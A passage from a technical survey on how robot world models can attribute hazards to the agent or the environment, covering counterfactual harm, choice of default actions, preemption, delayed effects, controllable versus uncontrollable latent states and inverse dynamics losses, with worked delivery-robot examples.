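The contrast is a difference between averages, which can hide harm. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) gives the example of a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both lower mortality from 50% to 20%, so the contrast with no treatment is −0.3 for each. But only the second treatment kills patients, and half of those it kills would have recovered without it.

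Richens and colleagues define an action's harm by counting only the cases in which the default would have turned out better, and its benefit by counting only those in which the default would have turned out worse. They prove that the action's expected utility minus the default's equals expected benefit minus expected harm. For deaths, the contrast is therefore harm minus benefit, which is 0 − 0.3 for the first treatment and 0.1 − 0.4 for the second. A robot that swerves away from a cart could be like the second treatment if it sometimes hits a bystander whom the cart would have missed.

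Outcome statistics alone cannot separate hazards caused by the agent from those caused by the environment, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment. Separating them requires a causal model of how the action combines with chance events. A simulator can supply one by replaying the same chance events under both actions. A learned world model can predict the right outcome probabilities for each action and still be wrong about how the same chance events would turn out under the other action.

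However, the averages do limit how many accidents could have happened anyway. Suppose an action raises the probability of a hazard from 0.001 under the default to 0.01. The contrast is only 0.009, but at least 90% of the accidents that follow this action would not have happened under the default. For rare hazards, this share is a better guide to the cause of an accident than the contrast.

### Standing still, braking or carrying on

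If standing still is the default action, a robot that stands still never counts as causing a hazard, even if it could easily have stepped aside. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, object to default actions for this reason. A doctor who follows the guidelines may prescribe a drug that causes a rare, severe allergic reaction. This harms the patient, but if following the guidelines is the default, comparing the doctor's action with the default shows no harm. Beckers et al. instead use a default level of well-being. An action does harm if it causes an outcome below that level and an alternative would have caused a better one.

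Suppose the robot has a 0.9 probability of being hit if it stands still and 0.1 if it steps aside. When it stands still, the contrast is 0 if standing still is the default and 0.8 if stepping aside is. Comparing with standing still shows whether the robot's movement created the danger. To get out of the way, the robot needs the comparison with the safest available action, which shows whether it could have avoided the danger.

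Whether failing to step aside also counts as causing harm depends on what the robot owes to others. In an example from Richens and colleagues, someone who decides not to give a friend a set of golf clubs has not harmed the friend, but a shop assistant who withholds clubs that a customer has paid for has done harm. The physical events can be the same in both cases, so the robot cannot determine the right default from sensor data alone.

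For a moving robot, standing still may not even be possible at the next step. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that doing nothing in a car on a highway probably leads to a crash, and they describe the design of safe defaults for continuous control as an open problem. Braking and carrying on are two obvious candidates, and they can give opposite verdicts. The probabilities are again invented:

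| Action taken | Hazard probability | Contrast with braking | Contrast with carrying on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on towards the edge | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Brake with a cart close behind | 0.60 | 0 | 0.50 |

Whether a robot counts as having caused an accident depends on which action is treated as the default. If the default is to keep driving, a robot that drives straight over an edge has not caused its fall. Similarly, a robot that stops suddenly in front of a cart has not caused the collision if the default is to brake.

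*Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2025) measures how much an agent's actual move reduces another agent's collision-free options, compared with the move others would normally expect. The expected move can be to keep the same speed and direction, or to slow down for someone ahead. If a pedestrian has 100 equally sized sets of safe moves when a robot makes the expected move, but only 40 when it cuts in, the robot's causal responsibility is 0.6. The measure does not require an accident, so it also covers near misses. But an agent that makes the expected move scores zero by definition.

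Corcoll and Vicente (2020), in *Disentangling Causal Effects for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, reject doing nothing as the default for comparison because an agent that does nothing while an enemy approaches still affects its own survival. They instead compare an action's effect with the most common effect across all possible actions, as predicted by a trained network. This needs no judgement about norms, but the result depends on the list of actions. If a robot can choose between three forward speeds and a stop, and all three speeds take it over a ledge, falling is the most common outcome and therefore counts as normal.

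The list of alternatives also matters in an example from Beckers and colleagues. A self-driving car is 8 seconds from hitting a stationary vehicle, and its driver, Bob, needs 10 seconds to take over. The car steers into a safety fence and injures Bob, though less severely than the collision would have. If the only alternative was to do nothing, the manufacturer can argue that the car prevented something worse. Bob replies that the car could have alerted him and he would have swerved around the obstacle. If Bob is right about his driving, adding this option to the model changes the verdict to what Beckers and colleagues call strict harm.

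### Two sufficient causes

Suppose the robot drives over the edge, but the cart would have pushed it over a second later if it had stood still. Philosophers call this *preemption*. The robot falls either way, so the contrast is $1 - 1 = 0$, even though its driving caused the fall and the cart never touched it.

The definition of actual causation that Beckers and colleagues use handles such cases. An action, compared with an alternative, is a cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

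- The action and the outcome both happened.
- The outcome changes if one switches to the alternative, possibly while holding some other variables at the values they actually had.
- No part of the stated cause is superfluous.

Let $R$ mean that the robot drives over the edge, $C$ that the cart is rolling towards it, $K$ that the cart pushes it over, and $F$ that it falls:

$$F = R \lor K, \qquad K = C \land \lnot R$$

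In the actual events, $R$, $C$ and $F$ are true and $K$ is false. Switching $R$ to false makes $K$ true, so the robot still falls. But if $R$ is switched to false while $K$ is held at its actual value, false, the robot does not fall, so its driving counts as a cause.

Applying this definition requires holding the cart's push fixed, so the world model must represent the push separately from the fall. A model that predicts only whether the robot falls can't be used this way. Richens and colleagues reach the same verdict in such cases by ignoring the causal path through the second threat. Beckers and colleagues object that whoever builds the model can influence the result by choosing which paths to ignore.

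A narrower definition of the event often avoids the problem. If the hazard is "the robot falls within the next second", the contrast is 1. But the contrast of 0 over a longer period is useful for a safety filter, because it correctly indicates that standing still would not have saved the robot and that the filter should look for a third action. An engineer investigating the accident needs to know instead that the robot failed to stop at the edge.

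### Delayed effects

Now suppose the robot knocks away a wedge that was holding the cart, drives further down the corridor and stops. Twenty steps later, the cart hits the robot. The robot is taking its default action at that step, so the contrast there is 0. The contrast at the step when the robot hit the wedge can be close to 1, but only if the comparison extends far enough to include the collision.

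Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, illustrate the same problem with a vase that an agent puts on a conveyor belt. The vase is still intact right after the action, and it later breaks whether or not the agent does anything more. They therefore simulate two futures at each step, one after the actual action and one after doing nothing, with no further action in either. They compare the two at every later step, giving later differences less weight. *Low impact agency* (2023) notes that comparing futures over a fixed window misses any effect that comes after the window ends. A longer window covers more effects but requires longer rollouts, in which a world model's errors accumulate.

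The definition of a hazard solves part of this problem. A robot that passes its braking point leaves the recoverable set at that step, so one step is enough to attribute the later fall to the robot. This doesn't hold for the wedge if the robot could still have moved away from the cart afterwards.

Comparing the agent's behaviour with inaction at each step can also fail to encourage the agent to undo an effect. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) describes an agent that opens a front door on its way out, which lets in wind that will break a vase. The step-by-step method penalizes the agent for opening the door but gives it no reason to close it. The paper therefore recommends comparing the agent's behaviour with what would have happened if it had done nothing since the start of the episode.

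This has a drawback for finding causes. If the delivery robot had done nothing since the morning, it would still be in its charging bay, and the cart could not have hit it. The collision would then count as agent-caused even though the robot was standing still, as would almost every accident outside the charging bay.

Comparing the present with the starting state would be worse than comparing it with a simulation of inaction because, as Krakovna and colleagues point out, it attributes every change in the surroundings to the agent. In one of their test environments, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person, and an agent penalized for irreversible changes takes the dish off the belt so that nobody can eat it.

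### Control is not the same as cause

Whether an agent can control an object is a separate question from whether it caused a hazard, because a hazard is an event that may involve several objects.

| | Agent-caused hazard | Environment-caused hazard |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot control the object | The robot drives into a fixed block | The cart hits the waiting robot |
| The agent can control the object | The robot pushes a crate onto someone's foot | A worker pushes the same crate into the waiting robot |

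The two distinctions differ even for an exogenous variable such as the cart. The robot's action does not affect the cart's motion before contact, but it can change the probability of a collision, which depends on the positions of both.

Some architectures split the latent state into a part the agent controls and a part it does not. If an engineer discards the second part as irrelevant, the world model loses the block, the cart and the edge of the loading dock. It then lacks information about hazards that the agent causes as well as those that the environment causes.

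### What a careful driver's log leaves out

Computing the contrast requires predictions for at least two actions in the same state. Let $v$ be the speed at which the robot approaches a cart and $a$ the change in speed that its driver commands, so that $v_{t+1} = v_t + a_t$. If the driver always brakes near carts by halving the speed, then $a_t = -0.5v_t$, and every logged transition also satisfies $v_{t+1} = 0.5v_t$.

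A model that learns this second rule predicts the log perfectly without using the action. A robot approaching at 2 metres per second keeps that speed if it doesn't brake, but the model predicts that it slows to 1 metre per second. Carrying on therefore looks as safe as braking, and the contrast between them is zero. More data from the same driver would not correct the error.

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, prove when training rules out such false models. They assume a linear system with Gaussian noise $\xi$:

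$$s_{t+1} = As_t + Ba_t + \xi_t$$

The observations reveal the whole state, though in a distorted form, and the model is a JEPA whose latent states must follow a standard Gaussian distribution. Their **Theorem 1** states that the best possible model recovers the state, up to a rotation or reflection, and the average effect of every action if two quantities are positive:

$$\gamma = \lambda_{\min}(R) - \lambda_{\max}(R)^2$$

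$$\rho = \lambda_{\min}\big(\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Cov}(a_t \mid s_t)]\big)$$

$R$ is the covariance of the predictable part of the next state, $As_t + Ba_t$, and $\lambda_{\min}$ and $\lambda_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest eigenvalues. A positive $\gamma$ means that every true state variable is easier to predict than nonlinear functions such as squares, so learning those functions instead would not reduce the encoder's prediction error.

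The second quantity, $\rho$, concerns cause and measures how much the actions still vary once the state is known, in the direction where they vary least. The careful driver computes the action from the state, $a_t = Ks_t$, so $\rho = 0$. The expected next state is then $(A+BK)s_t$, and the log determines only the sum $A+BK$, not how much of the change is due to the action. The driver may brake hard in some states and gently in others, but this variation doesn't help because the driver always makes the same choice in the same state.

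A little variation in the driver's actions is enough for the theorem to apply, but the model can still make large errors on other actions. In the proof of Theorem 3, Zhang and colleagues take a correct model and add an error proportional to the difference between the action and the driver's usual action in that state. If this difference has variance $\rho$ in the log, the added squared error there is $c^2\rho$ for some constant $c$. For actions that vary around the same average with variance 1, it is $c^2$, which is $1/\rho$ times as large. If the standard deviation in the log is 0.1, then $\rho = 0.01$, and a barely noticeable squared error in the log is 100 times as large for the other actions. The proof shows that such a model exists but doesn't show that training will find it.

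Zhang and colleagues tested this with four kinds of distorted observations and five runs each. They changed how much actions varied within a given state but kept the overall spread of actions the same. Without variation within a state, the models predicted the outcomes of logged actions accurately but made large errors for other actions. More variation improved the predictions for those other actions and the plans based on them. The encoder recovered the state well throughout. A latent state can therefore contain everything needed to determine the cause of a hazard while the latent dynamics predict the wrong outcome for the action not taken.

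The theorem does not fully cover the corridor. A fixed block is perfectly predictable, so $\lambda_{\max}(R) = 1$ and $\gamma$ cannot be positive. A positive $\gamma$ is sufficient but not necessary, and in the experiments the errors changed smoothly as $\gamma$ passed through zero. The theorem also guarantees only the average next state. If a cart is equally likely to roll left or right, its average position is in the middle, which is a poor guide to the chance of a collision.

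Hidden information can also mislead a model. Suppose a driver brakes near 95 loose carts and carries on near 5 that are chained to the wall, and the camera can't see the chains. The driver's actions vary between situations that look the same, and the log contains no accident after carrying on, so a model would learn that carrying on near carts is safe. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the observations contain the whole state, and Richens and colleagues by assuming that nothing unobserved affects both the action and the outcome. Without such an assumption, the log must include actions that vary independently of the chains, for example because a random number generator sometimes changes the command.

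### Trying the other action

Models trained mostly on successes can predict success when an action actually fails. In one case from *MiraBench* (2026), a test of robotic world models, a robot failed to lift a milk carton, but the model generated a successful lift. The paper attributes the error to training data that consisted mostly of successes. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, describe a related failure in which the prediction hardly depends on the action. They attribute it to gaps in the training data's coverage of state-action combinations.

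Adding failures to the data does not necessarily fix this, because a failure in one situation and a success in another do not show what the action changed. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, compared different actions from the same starting situation. They altered the actions in successful robot demonstrations from some point on, for instance by releasing an object too early, and ran the altered versions to see which failed. They then continued training existing models on the results, without changing the architecture or the loss.

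A simulation experiment compared training on the altered demonstrations with training on new failures of the robot's own policy, using the same number of failures per task, the same successful examples and the same amount of training. The model's predicted value was on average 0.124 higher for successful actions than for failing ones after training on the altered demonstrations, and 0.014 higher after training on the policy's own failures.

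In the main test, the share of 484 failures that the model rated as likely successes fell from 80% to 30%, and averaged 38% over four training runs. False alarms on successful actions rose from 31% to 38%. In one group of tasks with no altered demonstrations in training, the model predicted failure for nearly everything, so it rarely mistook a failure for a success but could not tell the two apart. A drop in failures mistaken for successes is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that a model has learned what effects actions have.

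Xu and colleagues also ran altered actions on a physical robot arm that moved a cup, where a failure does little damage. Doing the same with a car in traffic would be too dangerous, so *ReSim* (Yang, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) combined real driving videos with 88,000 clips from a driving simulator. An expert program controlled the car in some clips, and in others the steering and speed were random. On real roads that the model had not seen in training, adding the simulated data reduced its error in following an expert's route from 1.18 to 0.86. Dangerous manoeuvres had no true outcome to compare with, so people judged the videos. They preferred ReSim's videos to those of other models for realism and for following the commanded route, but this does not show that the predicted crashes would have happened.

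## Separating what the agent controls from what it does not

Engineers usually split a latent state into controllable and uncontrollable parts so that moving backgrounds don't affect the planner. In the corridor, the controllable part would represent the robot and the uncontrollable part would represent the rolling cart. The split helps with safety only if the model stores information about the cart and the planner uses the part that contains it.

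The idea comes from work on agents that learn by acting. *Independently Controllable Features* (2017) proposed that an agent can control some of the factors behind an image, and that training should tie features to that control. Thomas, Beaudoin and colleagues (2018), in *Disentangling the independently controllable factors of variation by interacting with the world*, rewarded an agent for *selectivity*, which is high when a behaviour changes the latent state in a direction that the agent's other possible behaviours would not. In a small maze game, the latent state developed separate directions for the agent's horizontal and vertical position. Training was unstable, however, and the agent often learned only some of the possible changes. Selectivity also does not reward representing an object that no behaviour can move, such as the cart, so representing it would depend on an added loss such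 as reconstruction.

### Three branches for driving

Pan, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Iso-Dream*, gave Dreamer a controllable state $c_t$ and an uncontrollable state $u_t$, each with its own dynamics:

$$c_{t+1} \sim p(c_{t+1} \mid c_t, a_t), \qquad u_{t+1} \sim p(u_{t+1} \mid u_t)$$

A third branch extracts whatever stays constant from the first few frames. Each branch generates an image, and learned masks, with a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel, blend the three images into one reconstruction. Since the reconstruction has to match the whole frame, the model lowers its loss by including the cart in one of the three images.

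Two measures keep the controllable branch from representing the whole scene. An inverse dynamics loss trains the branch so that the agent's last action can be inferred from its state. The decoder also draws the controllable image from the state predicted before the new frame arrived, while the uncontrollable image can use the new frame. If a cart unexpectedly starts to roll, the prediction does not include its motion, so the uncontrollable branch has to represent it.

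For driving, the agent also needs to know where other cars are going. Iso-Dream first rolls out the uncontrollable branch alone and then adds a weighted average of its states to the controllable state:

$$v_t = c_t + \sum_{j=0}^{\tau-1} w_j\,u_{t+j}, \qquad w_j = \frac{\exp(c_t \cdot u_{t+j})}{\sum_k \exp(c_t \cdot u_{t+k})}$$

The states most similar to $c_t$ get the largest weights, and the policy chooses its action from $v_t$. With $\tau = 5$, the policy can react to a car that will enter its lane four steps later.

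Pan and colleagues tested this in CARLA, a driving simulator, with rewards for progress along a highway and penalties for collisions and steering. Over three random seeds, Iso-Dream scored far above DreamerV2, an earlier version of DreamerV3. The score fell when they removed the inverse dynamics loss, and when they gave the policy only the current uncontrollable state instead of the forecasts. Removing the static branch lowered the score by about 15%. The score combines progress, collisions and steering, so it does not show how many crashes the forecasts prevented.

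In tasks with a video playing behind a simulated body, Pan and colleagues instead discarded the uncontrollable state before planning. This also worked well, with an average return of 911 on a walking task, against 655 for DreamerV2. But they used their own knowledge of each task to decide whether to use or discard that state. Someone would have to know in advance to treat the cart like the highway traffic rather than the background video.

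The two dynamics equations also leave out collisions. The next controllable state does not depend on $u_t$, so in a rollout the agent's car can drive through another car. Only the networks that predict reward and the end of the episode receive both states and could reflect the crash. $u_{t+1}$ also does not depend on $c_t$, so other drivers never brake for the agent. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Isolated Imaginations* (2023), which presents a successor called Iso-Dream++, adds a sparse influence of the controllable state on the future uncontrollable one. That could let the model represent other drivers braking for the agent, but for a crash to jolt the agent's own car, the uncontrollable state would have to influence the controllable one.

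### Planning with one half

*CF-JEPA* (Byrd, Wright and Ha, 2026) applies this division to LeWorldModel. Of the 192 numbers the encoder outputs, 128 form the controllable part, and only the predictor for this part receives the action. One loss trains the encoder to make the action recoverable from the controllable part. Another penalizes the encoder whenever a second network can recover the action from the other 64 numbers. SIGReg prevents collapse. The planner measures distance to the goal using only the controllable part.

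Byrd and colleagues added distracting coloured rectangles that slide along the edges of the image. The table gives success rates. The middle column is for the model by Ivashkov and colleagues, which uses an inverse dynamics loss without dividing the latent state.

| Task | LeWorldModel | Inverse dynamics, undivided | CF-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a thin arm, no rectangles | 86% | 66% | 61% |
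| Moving a thin arm, 2 rectangles | 7% | 10% | 48% |
| Pushing a block, no rectangles | 96% | 83% | 78% |
| Pushing a block, 2 rectangles | 1% | 86% | 87% |
| Pushing a block, 64 rectangles | not tested | 27% | 57% |

CF-JEPA pushed the block more successfully with two rectangles than with none. Byrd and colleagues suspect that SIGReg fills both halves whether or not there is anything uncontrollable to store. Without rectangles, some information about the block may therefore have ended up in the uncontrollable half, which the planner ignores. Consistent with this, a probe on the controllable half explained 10 percentage points more of the variance in the block's position when training had included the rectangles.

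Success rates on the cube task used in earlier experiments can also be misleading. Byrd and colleagues report that hiding the whole scene from the camera did not affect the planner's success on this task, as long as it had a meaningful goal state. The robot's built-in controller moves the gripper directly to a commanded position, so the planner needs little visual information about the arm. In a version of a reaching task where the planner did need that information, CF-JEPA came within 3 centimetres of the goal in 53% of trials, compared with 38% for the undivided model.

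None of the standard rectangles touched the agent or covered the task. The method assumes that the uncontrollable part never affects the controllable part, and Byrd and colleagues say that a person working next to the robot would require a different model. In the corridor, their planner would score driving into the cart's path the same as driving through an empty corridor. A safety filter that received both parts could still detect the danger if the uncontrollable part contained the cart.

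### CausalDreamer and the role of reward

Controllability alone does not separate the cart from the flickering lamp. Jha, Lukas and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDreamer*, published in October 2026, add relevance to reward as a second criterion, which gives four groups:

| | Affects reward | Does not affect reward |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent controls it** | The robot's position | The robot's shadow |
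| **The agent does not control it** | The cart | The flickering lamp |

Jha and colleagues start from a pretrained video model with 350 million parameters and freeze its encoder. Four small networks recode each frame's latent state into the four groups. Only the two controllable groups receive the last action, and only the two reward-relevant groups feed a network that predicts reward. All four together must reproduce the original latent state. They then fine-tune the dynamics model on the recoded states.

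They scored planning on a scale where random actions get 0 and an expert gets 1, with 20 episodes per task:

| Tasks | Pretrained model | CausalDreamer |
|---|---|---|
| Ten tasks from the training data | 0.175 | 0.199 |
| Six altered versions of those tasks | 0.246 | 0.307 |
| Four new environments | 0.028 | −0.055 |

A control model with the same amount of fine-tuning but no groups scored 0.167 on the ten familiar tasks, so extra training does not explain the gain. But about 70% of that gain came from one task, turning an object with a simulated finger. CausalDreamer also did worse than the pretrained model on all three altered maze layouts. Jha and colleagues ran no significance tests.

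They tested the division by reward by changing only the background of a scene. Of the resulting change in the code, 74–79% fell into the groups meant to be irrelevant to reward, compared with 44–46% in the corresponding parts of the original latent state. They did not test whether the controllable groups capture the effect of the action, and the architecture doesn't guarantee that they do. Each of the four networks receives the whole frame, so an "uncontrollable" group can encode the robot, and the fine-tuned dynamics model lets the action influence all four groups.

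The reward criterion does not help with a cart that has never hit the robot in the training data, because such a cart has never changed the reward. Jha and colleagues describe an older method, Denoised MDPs, that keeps only what is both controllable and relevant to reward. It would leave out the cart even after a collision that lowered the reward. They cite a later theoretical result that learning a good policy requires all the reward-relevant variables, including the uncontrollable ones.

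### Subtracting changes instead of dividing objects

Corcoll and Vicente, whose default is the most common effect across all possible actions, separate changes rather than objects. They subtract that default from the *total effect* of an action, $T(s,a) = s' - s$, and call the remainder the *controlled effect*:

$$C_{\text{eff}}(s,a) = T(s,a) - \operatorname*{mode}_{b}\, T(s,b)$$

Suppose the robot can drive forward, turn left, turn right or wait. The state lists the robot's position, the cart's position and the damage to the robot.

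| Situation and action | Total effect | Most common effect | Controlled effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot beside the cart's path, drives into it | (1, −2, 1) | (0, −2, 0) | (1, 0, 1) |
| Robot in the cart's path, waits | (0, −2, 1) | (0, −2, 1) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Robot in the cart's path, drives clear | (1, −2, 0) | (0, −2, 1) | (1, 0, −1) |

The cart's motion cancels in every row, but its effect on the robot does not. Damage counts as a controlled effect only when the robot drives into the cart's path, and avoiding damage appears as a controlled effect of −1. The calculation works because Corcoll and Vicente predict the whole next state, including the cart, before subtracting. It isn't possible with a model that has already discarded the cart.

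Corcoll and Vicente's hierarchical agent has a high-level policy that chooses an effect to bring about, such as moving a ball, and a low-level policy that finds the actions to do it. They tested the agent in a grid world where "demons" moved around on their own. The agent learned to pick up a ball about equally well with any number of demons when its goals were controlled effects. It did not learn the task with total effects when two or three demons were moving. When the demon stood still, total effects worked better because they did not require an extra prediction network. The agent received a list of objects rather than images, and every action had a fixed outcome. Corcoll and Vicente acknowledge that the high-level policy does not account for uncontrolled events the agent may depend on, such as a second agent's push on a heavy box.

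Animals face a related problem, because their own movements change what they see and hear. Their nervous systems use *efference copies*, signals derived from motor commands that help cancel the sensory results of the animal's own actions. *Policy-shaped prediction* (Hutson, Kauvar and Haber, 2024) applies this idea to DreamerV3. A small network tries to recover the previous action from the encoded image, and the encoder is trained to make that network fail. The dynamics model receives the action separately, so the encoder need not represent it. An inverse dynamics loss instead trains the encoder to make actions recoverable, although both methods aim to remove distractions.

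Hutson and colleagues also weight the reconstruction loss by how strongly each object in the image influences the current policy. They tested the full method on a running task with a background of coloured squares that depended entirely on the time and the agent's previous action. It scored 383, compared with 231 without the action-hiding part, 158 for DreamerV3 and 7 for Denoised MDPs. Controllability was a poor guide to relevance in this task because the agent partly controlled the background, which was useless for running.

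If the delivery robot could subtract its own motion exactly from the camera image, the cart's motion would remain, which would help distinguish the standing hit from the crossing. Policy-shaped prediction does not do this subtraction. It could also underweight the cart, because it gives an object that the current policy ignores as little as a tenth of the normal weight.

### Does inverse dynamics favour hazards that the agent causes?

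Most of the methods that divide the latent state use an inverse dynamics loss to find the controllable part, and some world models use such a loss without any division. There is a simple argument that this biases the latent state towards agent-caused hazards:

1. An inverse dynamics loss rewards only information that helps recover the action.
2. An approaching cart does not help recover the action until it changes what the action does.
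3. The encoder can therefore drop the cart without raising this loss.

The first premise follows from the definition of the loss. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), which popularized the method, describes the resulting features as relevant only for predicting the agent's actions. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) presents this as an advantage because it filters out things like drifting clouds. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) had warned that the method could also filter out important things the agent cannot immediately affect.

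The second premise can be made exact. Let $x$ be the state of the cart, $e$ the rest of the state, including the robot, and $\pi$ the policy that produced the data. Before contact, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(a \mid e,x,e',x') = \frac{\pi(a \mid e,x)\,P(e' \mid e,a)\,P(x' \mid x)}{\sum_b \pi(b \mid e,x)\,P(e' \mid e,b)\,P(x' \mid x)}$$

The factor $P(x' \mid x)$ cancels. If the policy also ignores the cart, so that $\pi(a \mid e,x) = \pi(a \mid e)$, then $x$ disappears from the formula, and a network that is never given the cart's state can recover the action as well as one that is.

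The traffic light in the proof by Rakelly and colleagues is another such case, and Ivashkov and colleagues observed the effect in a trained encoder. In one test, the images showed a dot that the agent moved and another that moved at random. Almost all the variation in the code lay in two dimensions, which matched the position of the controlled dot. In another test, the agent could move a triangle but not rotate it. A decoder trained on the code drew the triangle in the right place, but as a blurred average over all orientations.

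When the cart can hit the robot, $P(e' \mid e,a)$ becomes $P(e' \mid e,x,a)$, so the prediction now depends on the cart. Suppose the robot has moved forward by one metre, either because it drove or because the cart pushed it while it stood still. If both causes are equally likely, knowing about the cart provides one bit, which distinguishes them. But if such a case occurs in one transition in 10,000, the average gain is only 0.0001 bits. A one-step loss also rewards the encoder for representing the cart only when it is about to touch the robot, and by then it may be too late to brake.

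Experiments by Ivashkov and colleagues show that frequent contact with an object helps. From the code, a small nonlinear network could recover 98% of the variance in the position of a pushed block and 88% in its orientation. However, the agent's task was to push that block, whereas a delivery robot's log may contain no collisions with carts.

Ivashkov and colleagues also trained their encoder with a forward loss, which measures error in predicting the next latent state, but the encoder still left out the random dot. They explain that encoding the dot would raise the forward loss, because nobody can predict its motion, without lowering the inverse loss. A cart that rolls steadily is predictable, so encoding it would barely raise the forward loss. Leaving it out would not raise the loss either, since the model has to predict only what it encodes. Encoding the cart helps when a collision makes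 the robot's motion unpredictable without it, and this again depends on how often collisions occur in the data.

Iso-Dream's decoder has to reconstruct the cart long before contact, so its training favors storing the cart in a way that forward and inverse losses alone do not. In CF-JEPA, SIGReg requires the second half of the code to vary, but encoding the wallpaper could meet that requirement just as well as encoding a cart.

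*Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* (Efroni, Misra and colleagues, 2021) proves that one-step action recovery can merge even states that the agent controls. Recovering actions from observations further apart can require the encoder to represent more, as can the endpoint loss that Toso and colleagues use. Over 20 steps, the cart might block the robot, and the encoder would then need to represent the cart to infer the actions from the robot's final position. If the cart passes without affecting the robot, it stays irrelevant to recovering the actions, however many steps separate the observations.

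The formula also assumes that the policy ignores the cart. If a human driver brakes whenever a cart approaches, the cart helps predict the action. Ivashkov and colleagues mention this effect as a risk, because it can make an encoder keep distractions that correlate with certain actions. Here it would be welcome, because it would make the encoder keep the cart. But the cart helps only when the robot's own motion does not already reveal the action. If the code shows the robot's speed before and after braking, the cart may again add nothing.

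The argument therefore holds only in part. An inverse dynamics loss permits an encoder to discard the cart, and training on a log with few collisions does little to prevent this. But the loss favours variables the agent can control, which are not the same as hazards the agent causes. The agent causes both the drop and the crossing, yet predicting them requires information about the edge of the loading dock and the cart, respectively. The loss does little to make the encoder keep either, just as the maze encoder did not keep the block.

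*Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* distinguishes things the agent controls, things it cannot control but that can affect it (such as a vehicle driven by someone else), and things it cannot control and that do not affect it (such as moving leaves). According to the paper, good features should cover the vehicle and ignore the leaves. But an inverse dynamics loss can treat the two alike until the vehicle affects the agent.

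### What counts as exogenous noise

Several theorems guarantee that an algorithm can find the controllable part of a scene and filter out the rest. They concern an *exogenous block MDP*, a model of an environment that Efroni and colleagues introduced. In the notation used for the cart, its transitions have the form

$$P(e',x' \mid e,x,a) = P(x' \mid x)\,P(e' \mid e,a)$$

The definition by Dietterich and colleagues has $P(e' \mid x,e,a)$ as its second factor. Omitting $x$ from this factor means the exogenous part can't influence the agent's part in any way. Efroni and colleagues give the example of someone walking beside a pond while ducks swim past. In *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*, Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022) state that exogenous things "can never interact with the agent". Their example is a divided motorway, where a driver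 can ignore the cars beyond the barrier. They count an obstacle that blocks a robot arm as part of the state that matters for control.

Before contact, the cart is exogenous in the sense of Dietterich and colleagues, but it does not fit the stricter definition because it can knock the robot over. A proof that an algorithm safely discards ducks therefore does not show that it can safely discard the cart. *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* (2024) notes that an environment can have several valid divisions and looks for the one with the fewest controllable states. No valid division can treat a cart that affects the robot as exogenous.

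The theorems do not guarantee that an encoder will keep the cart either. If the cart belongs to the agent's part of the state, Lamb and colleagues' other assumptions apply to it: that part must change deterministically, and the agent must be able to get from any of its states to any other within a fixed number of steps. A cart that starts rolling by chance violates the first assumption. The second fails because the robot cannot move the cart to every position, and because there is no way back from the bottom of the loading dock.

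The algorithm by Efroni and colleagues tolerates a little randomness, but including the cart in the agent's part raises its data requirements. The number of episodes in their guarantee grows with the square of the number of states in that part. If the cart can be in 100 places independently of the robot, that part has 100 times as many states, and the guarantee requires about 10,000 times as many episodes.

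### Who caused the collision?

A divided latent state does not by itself identify the cause of a collision, because it separates the robot from the cart in the same way in both the standing hit and the crossing. Iso-Dream's masks would not identify the cause either, because when the camera is on the moving car, the agent's actions affect every pixel. Pan and colleagues therefore treat the motion of other cars as partly controllable and partly uncontrollable.

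The division can, however, make the comparison with a default action easier. Suppose a model forecasts the cart once and the robot twice, once for driving on and once for waiting. The numbers are distances in metres from the point where their paths cross:

| Step | Cart | Robot drives on | Robot waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The robot and the cart collide only if the robot drives on, so the collision is agent-caused relative to waiting. If the robot had started at the crossing point, waiting would also have led to a collision. Each comparison between driving on and waiting uses the same forecast of the cart, including any chance events. A model that does not separate what the robot controls from what it does not might simulate a fast cart for one action and a slow cart for the other, and so attribute a difference caused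 by chance to the action.

This works only if the uncontrollable part contains the cart, the hazard classifier receives both parts, and the robot's action has no effect on the cart before the collision. If the robot knocks away the wedge that holds the cart, a branch without access to the action predicts the same cart motion as if the wedge were still there. Comparing this action with leaving the wedge alone therefore shows no difference, and the model attributes the later collision to the environment.

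## Testing a representation with probes, interventions and rollouts

Engineers need more than a low training loss to tell whether a latent state separates hazards from safe transitions. They can train a probe to read a quantity from the latent state, edit the latent state to see whether the predictions depend on that quantity, or compare a rollout with what really happens.

### Linear and nonlinear probes

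A linear probe computes $\hat y = w \cdot z + b$ from a frozen latent state $z$, and training adjusts only the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. A nonlinear probe is usually a small neural network. Suppose one number in $z$ is the robot's position along the corridor and another is the cart's. A linear probe can compute the difference between them, but it can't detect a nearby collision from these two positions, because no weighted sum of them is high when the difference is close to zero and low when it is large in either direction. A small network can easily learn a function with this shape.

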